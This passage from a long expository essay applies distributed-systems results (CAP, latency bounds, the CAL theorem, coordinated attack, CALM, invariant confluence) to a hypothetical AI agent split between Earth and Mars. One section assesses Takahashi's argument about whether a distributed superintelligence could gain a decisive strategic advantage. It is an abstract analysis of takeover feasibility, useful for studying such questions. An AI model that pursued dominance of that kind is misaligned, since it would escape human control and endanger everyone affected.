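| Messages from Earth to Mars | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Messages from Mars to Earth | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
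| Messages to or from the third site | 12 minutes | 10 or 14 minutes |

The shifted run moves everything on Earth, including its clock, 2 minutes later and everything on Mars 2 minutes earlier. All delays stay within the permitted range, and the same events occur at each site at the same clock times as before. The third site therefore still reads 2, but Earth's write is now the later one, so the correct answer is 1.

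In Golab's theorem, d is the minimum delay, because the theorem covers every run with overlapping operations. Attiya and Welch use d for the maximum delay, because they study the worst case. If delays range from 10 to 14 minutes, an overlapping read and write take at least 10 minutes together in every run, and the worst-case read and write times add up to at least 14 minutes.

### How waiting grows with delay

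Kleppmann's alternative to CAP, *delay-sensitivity*, builds on these limits and gives the lowest possible operation times for each kind of consistency. An O(d) time grows in proportion to message delay, and an O(1) time does not depend on it.

| Consistency | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | O(d) | O(d) |
| Sequential consistency | O(1) | O(d) |
| Causal consistency | O(1) | O(1) |

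In the second row, a designer can instead choose fast writes and slow reads. *Causal consistency* requires only that nobody see an effect without seeing its causes. According to Kleppmann, causal consistency with eventual convergence is the strongest guarantee under which no operation has to wait for the network.

The first row is compatible with Attiya and Welch's instant linearizable reads because the two results make different assumptions. Kleppmann assumes that delay has no limit and that clocks are not synchronized. The instant reads need an uncertainty of zero, or clocks good enough to produce the same effect. In many networks the longest delay is far greater than the shortest, so u is nearly as large as d, and a wait of u/2 grows with d.

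Other work also finds that linearizable reads are slow without such help. *Light Cone Consistency* (2026) cites the LAW theorem, by which linearizable asynchronous replication rules out local reads. Nataf and Moses show that in an asynchronous system even a read may need a message chain to later operations. For example, a site that has read "taken" may have to pass this on so that no site later reads "free". *On Composition and Implementation of Sequential Consistency (Extended Version)* (2016) extends the contrast between the first two rows to asynchronous systems whose processes can crash.

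For an agent spread over two planets, distance and uncertainty about travel time are separate problems. If each message took between 10 and 11 minutes to cross, the uncertainty alone would require a write to take at least 30 seconds, but the read and write times would still have to add up to at least 10 minutes.

O-notation hides constant factors, so the table does not distinguish a 10-minute write from a 20-minute one. It does show which operations slow down when the link gets much worse. If we treat a six-hour break as a six-hour delay, an O(d) operation can take six hours, while an O(1) operation takes no longer than before.

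The relevant d also depends on the algorithm. If all writes go to one leader, d is the delay between the client and the leader. If a write needs a majority, d is the delay to the slowest member of the fastest majority, so a minority that loses contact does not slow the others down. Kleppmann describes COPS, which has a leader in each data center. It offers linearizability within each data center and causal consistency between data centers. An agent built this way could keep a linearizable record on each planet without waiting for the other.

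### The CAL theorem

These limits apply to fully consistent systems. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) examines how much waiting a system can save by accepting a given amount of inconsistency. Its CAL theorem relates consistency, availability and latency, all measured as times.

Each request gets a timestamp from the clock of the site where it arrives. Sites handle reads and updates in timestamp order. A system can also lag on purpose, by giving an update a later timestamp at the receiving site than it had at the sending site. The definitions are as follows:

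- *Inconsistency*, C_ij: the largest difference between an update's timestamp at the receiving site i and its original timestamp at site j. It is infinite if an update never arrives.
- *Unavailability*, A_i: the longest time between the arrival of a read request at site i and the moment when the site processes it.
- *Apparent latency*, 𝓛_ij: the largest difference between an update's original timestamp at site j and the time on site i's clock when the update arrives.
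- *Processing offset*, O_i: the longest time that a local write waits before site i begins to process it.

Apparent latency combines the sender's processing offset, computing time, network delay and the error between the two clocks. The receiver cannot distinguish the last three, so an error between the clocks has the same effect as a slow network.

The theorem states that in the worst case

A_i = max(O_i, max_j (𝓛_ij − C_ij)).

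A read with timestamp t at site i must reflect every update with a timestamp up to t. An update from site j that has timestamp t at site i originally had the timestamp t − C_ij, so it arrives by t − C_ij + 𝓛_ij at the latest. The read therefore has to wait 𝓛_ij − C_ij for updates from site j, and its overall wait is the largest such value across all sites.

Lee and colleagues write this relation for all sites at once in *max-plus algebra*, where the sum of two numbers (⊕) is the larger of them and their product is their ordinary sum. Let Γ be the matrix with the entries Γ_ij = 𝓛_ij − C_ij − O_j, and let A and O be the columns of all the A_i and O_i. Then

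A = O ⊕ ΓO.

For one site, this is A_i = max(O_i, max_j (Γ_ij + O_j)), the same formula as before. The matrix has a separate entry for each pair of sites, so an agent with sites on Earth, the Moon and Mars can use the actual delay for each link.

A partition is the limiting case in which apparent latency grows without bound. Unavailability or inconsistency must then grow without bound too, so Lee and colleagues regard CAP as a special case of their theorem. If an update from site j never reaches site i, latency and inconsistency are both infinite, and their difference is undefined in the paper's arithmetic. Lee and colleagues then treat site j as having no effect on site i's availability.

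CAL describes only systems that process events in timestamp order, whereas Golab's bound applies to every algorithm for a register. CAL's "strong consistency", with C_ij = 0 everywhere, means agreement on the order of timestamps, which may differ from the order in real time. If Earth's clock is a minute fast, Earth can finish a write at 12:00 with the timestamp 12:01. A read that begins on Mars 30 seconds later has an earlier timestamp and misses the write. Spanner's commit wait prevents such errors.

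### The Earth–Mars record in numbers

Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2023), in *Trading Off Consistency and Availability in Tiered Heterogeneous Distributed Systems*, give the formula for the simplest case. Every site broadcasts its writes immediately, so all processing offsets are zero, and every update gets a timestamp that is later by the same amount D. Then

A_i = max(0, max_j (𝓛_ij − D)).

If a crossing takes 10 minutes and the agent tolerates 4 minutes of staleness, a read takes 10 − 4 = 6 minutes. Suppose a client on Mars asks for the record at 12:05:

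| Staleness tolerated | Wait | Time of answer | Answer includes all writes on Earth up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 12:15 | 12:05 |
| 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 12:11 | 12:01 |
| 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 12:07 | 11:57 |
| 10 minutes | none | 12:05 | 11:55 |

In every row, the news from Earth is 10 minutes old when Mars answers, however long the wait. Waiting longer means the answer describes a moment closer to when the question was asked. A ship with two minutes to act can use this scheme only if it can accept a record of Earth's state 8 minutes before it asked.

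Designers can also use the formula to calculate how much latency a system can tolerate, given its limits on response time and inconsistency. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network of cash machines that must respond within 100 milliseconds and may be inconsistent for up to a second. Apparent latency in that network must not exceed 1.1 seconds.

The wait is 6 minutes only if the clocks on Earth and Mars agree. If the clock on Mars is a minute fast, messages from Earth appear to take 11 minutes to reach Mars, so the wait on Mars rises to 7 minutes and the wait on Earth falls to 5.

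It also assumes that neither site has to hear from the other before it can process and send its own writes. Otherwise each planet may end up waiting for the other. With a tolerance of 4 minutes, the equations for the processing offsets would be

O_Earth = max(0, 6 + O_Mars) and O_Mars = max(0, 6 + O_Earth).

No finite numbers satisfy both, so both sites would wait forever. In this example, the tolerances for the two directions must add up to at least 20 minutes, the round-trip time. So a tolerance of 4 minutes is enough for reporting what each planet has done, but not for decisions that each planet bases on the other's latest decision.

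A tolerance above zero can also make the planets apply conflicting writes in different orders, which leaves the replicas permanently different. If the tolerance is 4 minutes and the two writes are 2 minutes apart, each planet treats the other's write as later and keeps it. Lee and colleagues avoid this by comparing the original timestamps when they merge updates, so that both planets keep the later write.

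The following table compares the main designs for d = 10 minutes, with no time spent on computing:

| Design | Read | Write | Assumptions | If the network loses an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant reads, timed writes | none | 10 minutes | known constant delay, or synchronized clocks and a known maximum | Earth reports "done", Mars stays stale |
| Local reads, acknowledged writes | none | 20 minutes | both crossings take 10 minutes; no synchronized clocks | the write waits until a copy gets through |
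| CAL, 4 minutes of staleness | 6 minutes | none | synchronized clocks, known maximum delay, zero processing offsets | the site must wait longer or answer without the update |

The second design guarantees regularity, but it guarantees linearizability only if reads also wait for unfinished writes. In the third, reads can miss up to 4 minutes of finished writes.

For the choice in the last row, *Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) describes a mechanism that lets a designer set the longest wait in advance. A site may process an event with timestamp t once it has heard from all other sites up to t, or once its own clock reads t + maxwait. If maxwait is at least as long as the greatest apparent latency, all sites process events in the same order. A message that arrives too late triggers a separate fault-handling program.

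How long a system should wait depends on whether acting late or acting without confirmation is worse. Paladino and colleagues would let a remotely operated aircraft door wait forever for confirmation that a ramp is in place, because opening the door while it is armed releases the evacuation slide. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite example of a car with both a brake pedal and a slower camera-based braking system. When the driver presses the pedal, the car should brake at once, without waiting for camera data.

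## Whether a divided agent must choose between acting and staying coherent

In a paper published in Japanese in 2018 and in English in 2023, Takahashi uses the CAP theorem to argue that a distributed superintelligence is limited in what it can do in a given time. The wider question is whether a single AI system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which Takahashi defines as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents.

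### Takahashi's argument

The farther apart an agent's main computing elements are, the more the speed of light limits how fast it can respond. Similarly, the brain's size and the speed of its nerve signals help explain its response time of about 100 milliseconds. A large agent might get around this limit by placing copies of itself wherever it expects to need them. The copies could respond to local events at once and coordinate in the background, using predictions of what is about to happen.

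Copies that decide using the same information have to replicate it, and Takahashi uses CAP and the result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (FLP) to show that this replication has limits. Takahashi concludes that there is an upper limit on the response speed a distributed system can guarantee, and therefore on the computing power an agent can use within a given response time. Running more copies would not extend the agent's advantage indefinitely.

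Takahashi uses the "pick two" form of CAP, in which a system can guarantee at most two of the three properties. This wrongly suggests that an agent could choose to have links that never fail. A bigger problem is that CAP sets no time limit, so it doesn't limit how fast an agent can respond. Neither does FLP, which concerns whether the sites are certain to decide at all. FLP rules out only a guarantee of consensus, and many runs still end in a quick decision, whereas Takahashi describes it as showing that a single process failure makes consensus in finite time impossible.

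Takahashi concedes that a system can often avoid both difficulties if it can wait long enough for failures to clear. The remaining claim is about speed, and the latency bounds support it much better. A linearizable read and write together take at least one message delay, and claiming the only fuel reserve takes as long as a message needs to cross the whole agent, even on perfect links.

The limit on computing power follows from the speed of light alone. If a site must respond to a local event within a time T, a distant computer can contribute to the response only if news of the event can reach it and its result return within T. The computer must therefore be within cT/2 of the site, where c is the speed of light. For a site on Earth with two minutes to respond, this is one light-minute, or about 18 million kilometres. The Moon is within that range, but no other planet comes that close to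 Earth.

However, rivals face the same limit. In a two-minute contest near Mars, neither the agent nor its opponent can use computers on Earth. The agent loses the benefit of its size but does not become weaker than a smaller opponent. In a contest that lasts for years, it can use all its computers. Distance therefore makes it harder for the agent to dominate a place quickly, but does not rule out its doing so slowly.

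*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) also moves from CAP to speed. It compares CAP to a tension in teams of AI agents, which can either wait until all members share the same understanding of a fact or answer sooner. This is closer to PACELC's trade-off between latency and consistency, since nothing in the example has failed.

### The argument as five premises

With the deadline stated openly, the argument has five premises:

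1. The parts of the agent share a value that must behave like a single copy.
2. Any part may change the value, and any part may need it.
3. Every part must act by a deadline.
4. Messages from the other parts may not arrive by then.
5. A part that acts on a stale value makes the agent incoherent.

The first four premises lead to the version of CAP with a time limit, in which some part must sometimes miss its deadline or use a stale value. The fifth applies this result about data to agents. Each premise holds for only some decisions.

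Much of the information an agent's parts share never changes, such as a goal fixed by its designers, so each part can keep its own copy. Other information changes but doesn't have to match everywhere. Burgess thinks that observers in a distributed system should expect to see the world differently, and that each has to find consistency from its own perspective. This is reasonable for weather forecasts, where two planets can work with different estimates. It doesn't help with a single shared value like the fuel reserve, because the tank holds enough for only one mission, whatever the two sites' estimates are.

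The assumption that any part may change the record or need it is stronger than the argument requires. The proof of CAP uses one write on one side and one read on the other, so the problem remains if only Earth may change the record but Mars has to read it. The problem disappears if the part that changes the record is also the only part that needs it, and designers can often arrange this.

**Every part must act by a deadline.** Takahashi's concession about waiting applies here, since an agent that can wait for the link to return does not face the choice. Gilbert and Lynch remark that in most real systems a response that comes late enough is as bad as none. Delay can be worse for an agent than for a database, because a ship keeps moving towards an obstacle while it decides whether to turn. Waiting is then itself an action, though it may be harmless if the ship is parked.

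By definition, messages within a very large agent arrive too late for at least some of its decisions, even if its links never fail. Burgess claims more broadly that a system cannot be globally consistent if it changes faster than information can reach all its parts. This is too strong for records that the agent controls. With the timed algorithms of Attiya and Welch, the copies on both planets change together, even with a new entry every minute. But the agent cannot delay events in the world. If the fuel tank springs a leak, the level falls immediately, and the part of the agent on Mars cannot know until the news arrives.

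**Whether acting on a stale value makes a team of agents incoherent depends on what its members are supposed to agree about.** *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an AI agent that picks a bug from a list and starts to fix it, although another agent resolved it ten minutes earlier. The work is wasted, but both agents want the same thing and neither has damaged what the other did.

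### Four kinds of coherence

The parts of an agent can agree in their records, goals, actions or experience, and the theorem does not affect all of these equally.

| Coherence of | The parts agree if | Does CAP limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Records | they all use the same up-to-date values | yes |
| Goals | they would prefer the same outcomes if they had the same information | only if the goals can change while the parts are separated |
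| Actions | what they do fits together | if the right action depends on a shared record |
| Experience | they have a single point of view | no, it concerns only requests and responses |

Takahashi also cites integrated information theory, which holds that a unified experience requires the elements of a system to share information, and infers that distance slows any decision based on such an experience. This inference depends on a theory of consciousness, and CAP is not evidence for or against it.

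CAP applies to an agent's goals if the agent can revise them, because the current goal is then a shared record that can go stale. Suppose the copy on Earth decides at noon that the agent should stop mining an asteroid because it may contain life. Until 12:10, the copy on Mars still has the old goal and may act on it. Goals can't go stale if both copies had them from the start and neither may change them.

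The following three cases separate the kinds of coherence further.

#### Same goals, different news

At noon, the agent's Earth site calculates that debris will hit the northern settlement on Mars at 12:08. Only the Mars site has a record of a crack in the northern shelter. Together, these facts mean that the agent should evacuate the settlement, but Earth's warning reaches Mars at 12:10, two minutes after the impact.

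*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines a group as having *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would also know the fact. The agent has distributed knowledge that the settlement needs evacuating, but neither part knows it. If a computer's processors all base their knowledge on one shared memory, each processor knows everything the group has distributed knowledge of, because they all know the same things.

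The two halves have the same goals throughout. Mars would have ordered the evacuation if it had known what Earth knew, and it did nothing unreasonable given what it knew. We do not call a person incoherent for acting at 12:08 without knowing the contents of a letter that arrives at 12:10. The fifth premise is therefore false if it refers to goals.

Parts of an agent can share the same goals and still take conflicting actions. In *postmodern warfare*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagines military drones that each carry a copy of their commander's program. At any time, three to five of these copies broadcast orders, and the drones follow the majority. Since the program is deterministic, copies with the same input give the same orders, and losing one copy does no harm. Another participant replies that half of the broadcasting copies might receive an update that the other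 half miss. The two halves would then give different orders, and each drone would follow the majority of the copies it could hear. Giving every copy the same input is itself a data replication problem, so using identical programs does not avoid CAP.

#### Two promises

Suppose both replicas of the fuel record read "free". At noon, Earth promises the fuel to a mining company and Mars promises it to a hospital ship. Both sites know about both promises by 12:10, and their records, goals and regrets may agree completely from then on, but the agent can still keep only one of the promises.

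The fifth premise is most convincing here. If outsiders treat the agent as one party, it has committed itself to something impossible, and later agreement between its parts does not release it from either promise. Outsiders can also cause the problem on purpose, since two allies can arrange in advance to ask both sites for the fuel at noon without a fast link of their own.

Burgess's *promise theory*, a way to describe distributed systems, offers a possible remedy. Its first rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behavior, and any promise that relies on others must be conditional on what they do. If we treat each site as an agent, Mars can promise the fuel "unless Earth has already committed it". The two promises are then compatible, but the hospital ship has received a weaker promise and may have to wait until 12:10 to find out whether it will get the fuel.

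#### The part that stops

With the space station added as a third site, the agent can require a majority of the three to agree before any site commits the fuel. If Mars loses contact with the others, it stops making commitments, while Earth and the station carry on. The fuel cannot go to two missions, and the agent as a whole continues to act.

CAP counts an agent that cannot use its Mars site as unavailable, because one working site does not answer. The agent can still act, like a person who cannot use one hand for an hour. The theorem rules out having every part of the agent act on the shared record at all times while the record stays consistent, but it does not force the agent as a whole to choose between acting and staying coherent.

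The comparison fails if the agent needs that site in particular. If the only ship that can save the settlement is near Mars, it does not help that Earth and the station can still make decisions. Majorities are also useless for very short deadlines, because even the two sites closest to each other need 12 minutes to exchange a question and a reply. When a decision is due in two minutes, each site is a minority of one even though all the links work, and if every site stops, the agent does nothing.

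### The coordinated attack problem

So far, the parts have needed to know the current value of a record. Some plans also require them to act together, and an older impossibility result, the *coordinated attack problem*, applies to these plans. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, Gray introduced the problem and Yemini and Cohen proved that it has no solution. It was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

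In Halpern and Moses's story, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and their generals can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour to cross but may get lost or captured. On this night, everything goes smoothly. How long do the generals need to agree on an attack?

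Two generals whose messages may be lost can never coordinate an attack if each insists on being certain that the other will attack too. The proof uses induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack.

1. No messages are not enough, because the second general would not know about the plan.
2. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had been lost.
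3. Since neither may attack alone, the other general must then attack whether or not the last message arrives. The message makes no difference, so k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

An agent with parts on Earth and Mars has the same problem if it wants to launch a ship from each planet at the same time and would lose any ship that goes alone. The part on Earth proposes a launch, the part on Mars confirms, and the part on Earth confirms the confirmation, but neither part can ever be certain that the other will launch.

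### Why the generals need common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of what the generals know. Let φ be a fact and Eφ mean that everyone in the group knows φ. Then

E¹φ = Eφ, and Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ).

So E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ. A fact is *common knowledge*, written Cφ, if Eᵏφ holds for every k.

A coordinated attack requires common knowledge that both generals are attacking. If both are attacking, the first general would also attack in any situation that looks the same from the first hill. A correct protocol ensures that the second general attacks in all these situations too, so the first knows that both are attacking. The same is true of the second general. So whenever both attack, both know it, and repeating the argument shows that both know that they both know it, and so on.

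Messages cannot supply infinitely many levels of knowledge, since each adds at most one. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can get lost, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. Common knowledge is shared by everyone in a group or by no one. If the last message to arrive had been lost, some member other than its recipient would have noticed no difference, so the group's common knowledge would have been the same. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message in turn, until none are left.

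A divided agent can use two exceptions. If every part can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Whatever the designers built into every part before the parts separated can also be common knowledge from the start. A plan to launch at noon on a certain day needs no messages if it was made before the ship left for Mars. The generals need messages because they are trying to agree on a new plan while apart.

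The problem therefore differs from CAP in two ways. It concerns what the parts do at the same time, rather than what a stored record contains. Also, a read can wait until the link returns and then give the right answer, but another message never makes the generals certain, even if it arrives. The generals can stay coherent if neither attacks, and Halpern and Moses show that under every protocol that rules out a lone attack, neither ever does.

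### Distance and uncertain delays

Using an example with two processors called R2 and D2, Halpern and Moses show that the difficulty in attaining common knowledge comes from not knowing exactly how long a message takes. A large agent's slow messages would not by themselves prevent common knowledge.

In the two-planet version of the example, every message arrives, but it takes between 10 and 14 minutes, and the sites have no shared clock. If Earth sends a message at noon, it can be sure at 12:14 that Mars has it. Mars must wait 4 minutes after the message arrives to be sure that Earth is sure. The message may arrive as late as 12:14, so Earth does not know until 12:18 that Mars is sure. Each further round of "Earth knows that Mars knows" takes another 4 minutes, so common knowledge never arises. If every message took exactly 10 minutes, and both sites knew this, the message would be common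 knowledge at 12:10.

Requiring less than perfect simultaneity helps. In the example, Mars can launch when the message arrives, between 12:10 and 12:14, and Earth can launch at 12:12. The two launches are then never more than 2 minutes apart. The table shows which kinds of joint action a protocol can guarantee if neither part is to act without a message:

| Messages | Same instant | Within a fixed time of each other | Both eventually |
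|---|---|---|---|
| may get lost, with no guarantee that any will arrive | no | no | no |
| always arrive, but may take any length of time | no | no | yes |
| always arrive in 10 to 14 minutes, no shared clock | no | yes | yes |
| always arrive in exactly 10 minutes, or within a known limit and with a shared clock | yes | yes | yes |

The first row applies when messages may be lost forever. In that case, no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. The second row applies if the sites keep resending lost messages until they get through.

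Halpern and Moses doubt that the last row ever describes a real system exactly, because when a processor starts and how long a message takes are always somewhat uncertain. Strictly speaking, then, people and machines never gain common knowledge of anything new by communicating. For most purposes this hardly matters, since two launches a millisecond apart work as well as simultaneous ones.

An agent might also send news and immediately act as though it were common knowledge. Halpern and Moses compare this to a database whose sites commit a transaction at slightly different times, which leaves a "window of vulnerability" while the sites disagree. The window may be short enough to ignore in a data center, but it lasts at least 10 minutes between Earth and Mars.

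### Settling for a small risk

Real generals would attack if they were confident enough. Halpern and Moses note that if messages are likely to arrive, a protocol can make it very likely that when one general attacks, the other will too. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) takes such cases as evidence against the usual models, which predict that the generals will not attack even when attacking would be rational. Lederman would give up the assumption that the generals have common knowledge of each other's rationality. This objection to the models' prediction does not affect the theorem, because the proof requires only that a lone attack never happen.

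The minimum risk depends on how messages get lost. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) shows that in the worst case, where an adversary chooses which messages arrive, the chance of disagreement with R rounds of messages is at least 1/R. The proof compares a run in which no message arrives and a site must not attack with one in which the site receives every message and must attack. R steps link the two runs, and each can raise the site's chance of attacking by no more than the permitted chance of disagreement.

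An algorithm by Varghese and Lynch achieves exactly 1/R. One site secretly picks a random number from 1 to R and sends it along with its messages. Each site tracks its *information level*, which is 1 when it has heard from all the others, 2 when it knows that they have all reached level 1, and so on. A site attacks if it knows the secret number and its level is at least that high. The levels of two sites never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if the secret number equals the higher level. The adversary can make the levels differ but cannot see the number.

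If losses are random, the risk falls much faster. Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum (2026), in *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast*, consider sites that each prefer one of two plans and must settle on the same one. If they all prefer the same plan from the start, they must choose it. Each message independently arrives with probability p and is lost with probability q = 1 − p. For two sites and r rounds, the lowest possible chance of disagreement is

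(min{p² + q², q})ʳ.

With p = 0.9, this is 0.1ʳ. A site achieves it by choosing plan 1 whenever it knows of a site that prefers plan 1, and using that choice as its preference in the next round. Certainty remains impossible however many rounds there are.

For an agent with 10-minute rounds, the difference is large:

| Chance of disagreement | Time needed if an adversary picks the losses | Time needed if a random tenth of messages is lost |
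|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 17 hours | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 days | 30 minutes |

The two columns come from slightly different tasks, but most of the difference comes from how messages get lost. The last column assumes random losses, which is a fair model of interference on a working link but too optimistic for a partition. When a relay fails for six hours, it loses every message in that time, so three attempts in half an hour are no better than one.

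### The strongest version of the argument

A divided agent may have to choose between acting and staying coherent even when no message is lost. Suppose one part must act by a deadline, and another part has one of two possible histories. If nothing that distinguishes the two histories can reach the first part in time, and no action is acceptable in both, then no program can guarantee an acceptable action.

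Flipping a coin does not help. Let w₀ and w₁ be the chances that the part acts unacceptably in the two histories. It has the same information in both, so it chooses each action with the same probability in both. Since no action is acceptable in both, the chances of an acceptable action in each add up to at most 1, and therefore

w₀ + w₁ ≥ 1.

If the Mars site always treats the fuel as free, it is wrong whenever Earth has taken it and right otherwise. A program can shift the errors from one history to the other but cannot remove them.

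A divided agent must choose between acting and staying coherent only when no action is acceptable in both histories. If the Mars mission can wait a day, Mars does not face the choice, because holding back is acceptable whether or not Earth has taken the fuel. Mars also avoids the choice if it has a second tank. But if the launch window closes at 12:05, holding back wastes the mission if the fuel is free, and launching causes a conflict if Earth has taken it.

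Even then, the result rules out only a guarantee that the agent can both act and stay coherent. Suppose Earth takes the fuel in 3% of such cases. A Mars site that always launches is right 97% of the time, and launching is the better policy unless a conflict is more than about 32 times as bad as a wasted mission. The agent can make this calculation before its parts separate, and both sites can then follow the rule without communicating.

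## Decisions that need no agreement between the parts

The fuel reserve is a hard case because a claim by one site rules out a claim by the other. Much of an agent's work is easier. If the Mars site maps a crater while the Earth site studies a comet, neither can invalidate the other's work, and it hardly matters when they exchange results. Database theorists have worked out which tasks are like this, and their findings show how much of an agent's activity the theorems cover.

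### Conclusions that later news cannot overturn

Suppose the agent has lost a probe and both sites are looking for it. Each site keeps a list of sightings and sends new entries to the other. The Mars site can add a sighting as soon as it makes one. It can also report everything on its list without asking Earth, because news from Earth can only add entries and never makes an existing one wrong. Once all messages have arrived, both lists contain the same sightings, whatever order the messages came in.

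Declaring that nobody has seen the probe is harder. If Earth sees it at 12:00 and Mars declares at 12:05 that nobody has, Earth's message will arrive at 12:10 and show that the declaration was wrong.

Collecting sightings is a *monotone* task, which means that new information never withdraws an earlier conclusion. For a program P that turns a set of facts into a set of conclusions, the condition is

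if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T).

A program that lists sightings meets this condition, since P(S) = S. A program that reports their absence fails it, because it concludes "none" when S is empty and has to withdraw that conclusion as soon as there is a sighting.

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotone. Hellerstein proposed it as a conjecture in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues later proved it for database queries. Hellerstein and Alvaro explain the theorem in *Keeping CALM* (2019).

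"Consistent" here means that the final output does not depend on the order or timing of messages, but answers can still be out of date. At 12:05 the Mars site may report a list without Earth's noon sighting, a stale read that linearizability would forbid. Hellerstein and Alvaro conclude that monotone programs can have all three CAP properties at once, but this holds only for their weaker kind of consistency. The agent's list will never contradict itself, but the Mars site may send a search party to the wrong place because Earth's sighting has not arrived.

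The proof also has to distinguish coordination from ordinary data exchange. Ameloot and colleagues say that a program coordinates if it must send messages however the data are spread over the machines, even when one machine has everything. If all the sightings are on Mars, the Mars site can list them without sending a message. But before it can declare that no sighting exists, the Mars site must check with Earth, even if Earth has no data.

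### Provisional answers, final answers and commitments

Sometimes a site can declare by itself that something is absent. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012), which *Keeping CALM* builds on, shows that some seemingly non-monotone tasks need no coordination if sites may draw conclusions about which facts do not exist. Suppose the designers give each site its own region of the sky, and only that site records sightings there. The Mars site can then declare at once that its region has no sightings.

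More recently, *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) extended the theorem beyond database queries, proving both directions in a more general model of distributed computing. Hellerstein's *Complete CALM* (2026) goes further and describes any task by a table of the permitted outputs for each possible input. The table comes with a rule for when one output *extends* another, meaning that it contains all of the other's information.

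In this framework, a small change of wording can remove the need for coordination. Mars can report "no sighting so far" immediately because a later sighting would not contradict it, but a later sighting would contradict "no sighting exists" as a final answer. Hellerstein gives the example of an election with three voters. After one vote for each candidate, an official can announce that there is no majority yet, but can announce a final tie only by closing the polls before the third vote arrives.

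A similar trick can make deletions safer. Online shops often keep one growing list of the items a customer has added to a cart and another of those removed. The agent could handle mistaken sightings this way, and both lists would be monotone. But the set of sightings left after subtracting the withdrawals could still shrink, so a site could act on a sighting that the other site has already withdrawn.

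Many tasks have more than one acceptable output. For these, Hellerstein replaces monotonicity with *lifted monotonicity*. If i is the input so far and j is the same input or a larger one, any finite set of outputs permitted at i must have a common extension among the outputs permitted at j. The fuel reserve fails this test even if no further input arrives. When both sites have asked for the fuel, "Earth gets it" and "Mars gets it" are both acceptable, but no output extends both.

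Hellerstein calls choosing one of them a *commitment*, an irrevocable decision that rules out a possibility not covered by any that remain. Three patterns recur in tasks that need commitments: ordering simultaneous events, choosing among competing values, and shutting out an input before it arrives. Claiming the fuel is a choice among competing values, and declaring that no sighting exists shuts out any later sighting.

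Hellerstein also derives a general version of CAP. During a partition, sites can give every response a task permits and stay consistent if and only if those responses satisfy a form of lifted monotonicity. Gilbert and Lynch's register is one task that does not meet this condition. But some commitments need no coordination. Each voter in the election commits to a candidate alone, and a partition between voters does no harm because nobody else can cast the same ballot.

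### Rules that survive a merge

An agent may tolerate temporary differences between copies of its records, as long as they never break certain rules. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) call such a rule an *invariant* and ask when it will still hold if sites update their copies separately and merge them later.

Let D₁ and D₂ be two states that sites can reach from a common starting point without breaking the rule. The operations are *invariant confluent* if the merged state, D₁ ⊔ D₂, always obeys the rule too. Bailis and colleagues prove that sites can keep the rule, stay available and converge without coordination exactly when this condition holds. In that case, each site only has to check its own state. Otherwise, sites on two sides of a partition can make updates that each obey the rule but break it when merged.

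Suppose the tank holds 100 tonnes, and the rule is that the recorded level must never fall below zero. Deliveries preserve the rule. If Earth records a delivery of 20 tonnes and Mars one of 30, the merged level is 150. Withdrawals do not. If each site withdraws 60 tonnes, each sees 40 left, but the merged level is −20. (The merge has to count both withdrawals. If it just kept the later write, the record would show 40 tonnes of fuel that do not exist.)

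Updates can also conflict when they concern different things. Bailis and colleagues mention a database that must always contain at least one user. If only two users remain and two sites each delete a different one, the database ends up with none. The agent would have the same problem if at least one of two guard ships had to stay on watch and two sites each sent a different ship home.

Sometimes a looser request avoids the conflict. Earth and Mars cannot both assign catalogue number 7 to different asteroids, but each can assign an unused number without consulting the other if Earth uses only odd numbers and Mars only even ones.

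Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, to see how often real applications need coordination. Only two of its twelve rules needed it, because they required consecutive order numbers. A prototype that coordinated only where necessary, and only within single servers, processed 12.7 million orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best.

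A wholesaler's database mostly records what has happened, whereas an agent also has to choose what to do, so we cannot infer that ten twelfths of an agent's decisions need no agreement. Bailis and colleagues stress that the method protects only the rules somebody has written down. If the designers forget to forbid promising the same fuel twice, two conflicting promises will merge without warning.

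### Giving the fuel to one site

The simplest way to stop two sites from making conflicting commitments is to let only one of them choose. If the Earth site owns the reserve, it can commit the fuel at once. The Mars site has to ask, which takes 20 minutes, and gets no answer while the relay is down. If Mars needs the fuel at noon for a launch window that closes at 12:05, the mission is lost even if Earth has no use for the fuel.

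The owner could also be the tank's controller, which would serve the first order to arrive and reject the next. This would prevent double use, but each site would still have to wait for the controller's reply before promising the fuel.

Ownership works less well when a decision needs several resources. Suppose Earth owns the fuel, Mars owns the launch pad, and two missions each need both. Earth may give the fuel to one mission while Mars gives the pad to the other, and then neither can fly. Hellerstein describes the same difficulty in databases: if two transactions both use two items with different owners, the owners may put the transactions in opposite orders, so they have to agree on a single order.

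### Splitting the fuel into quotas

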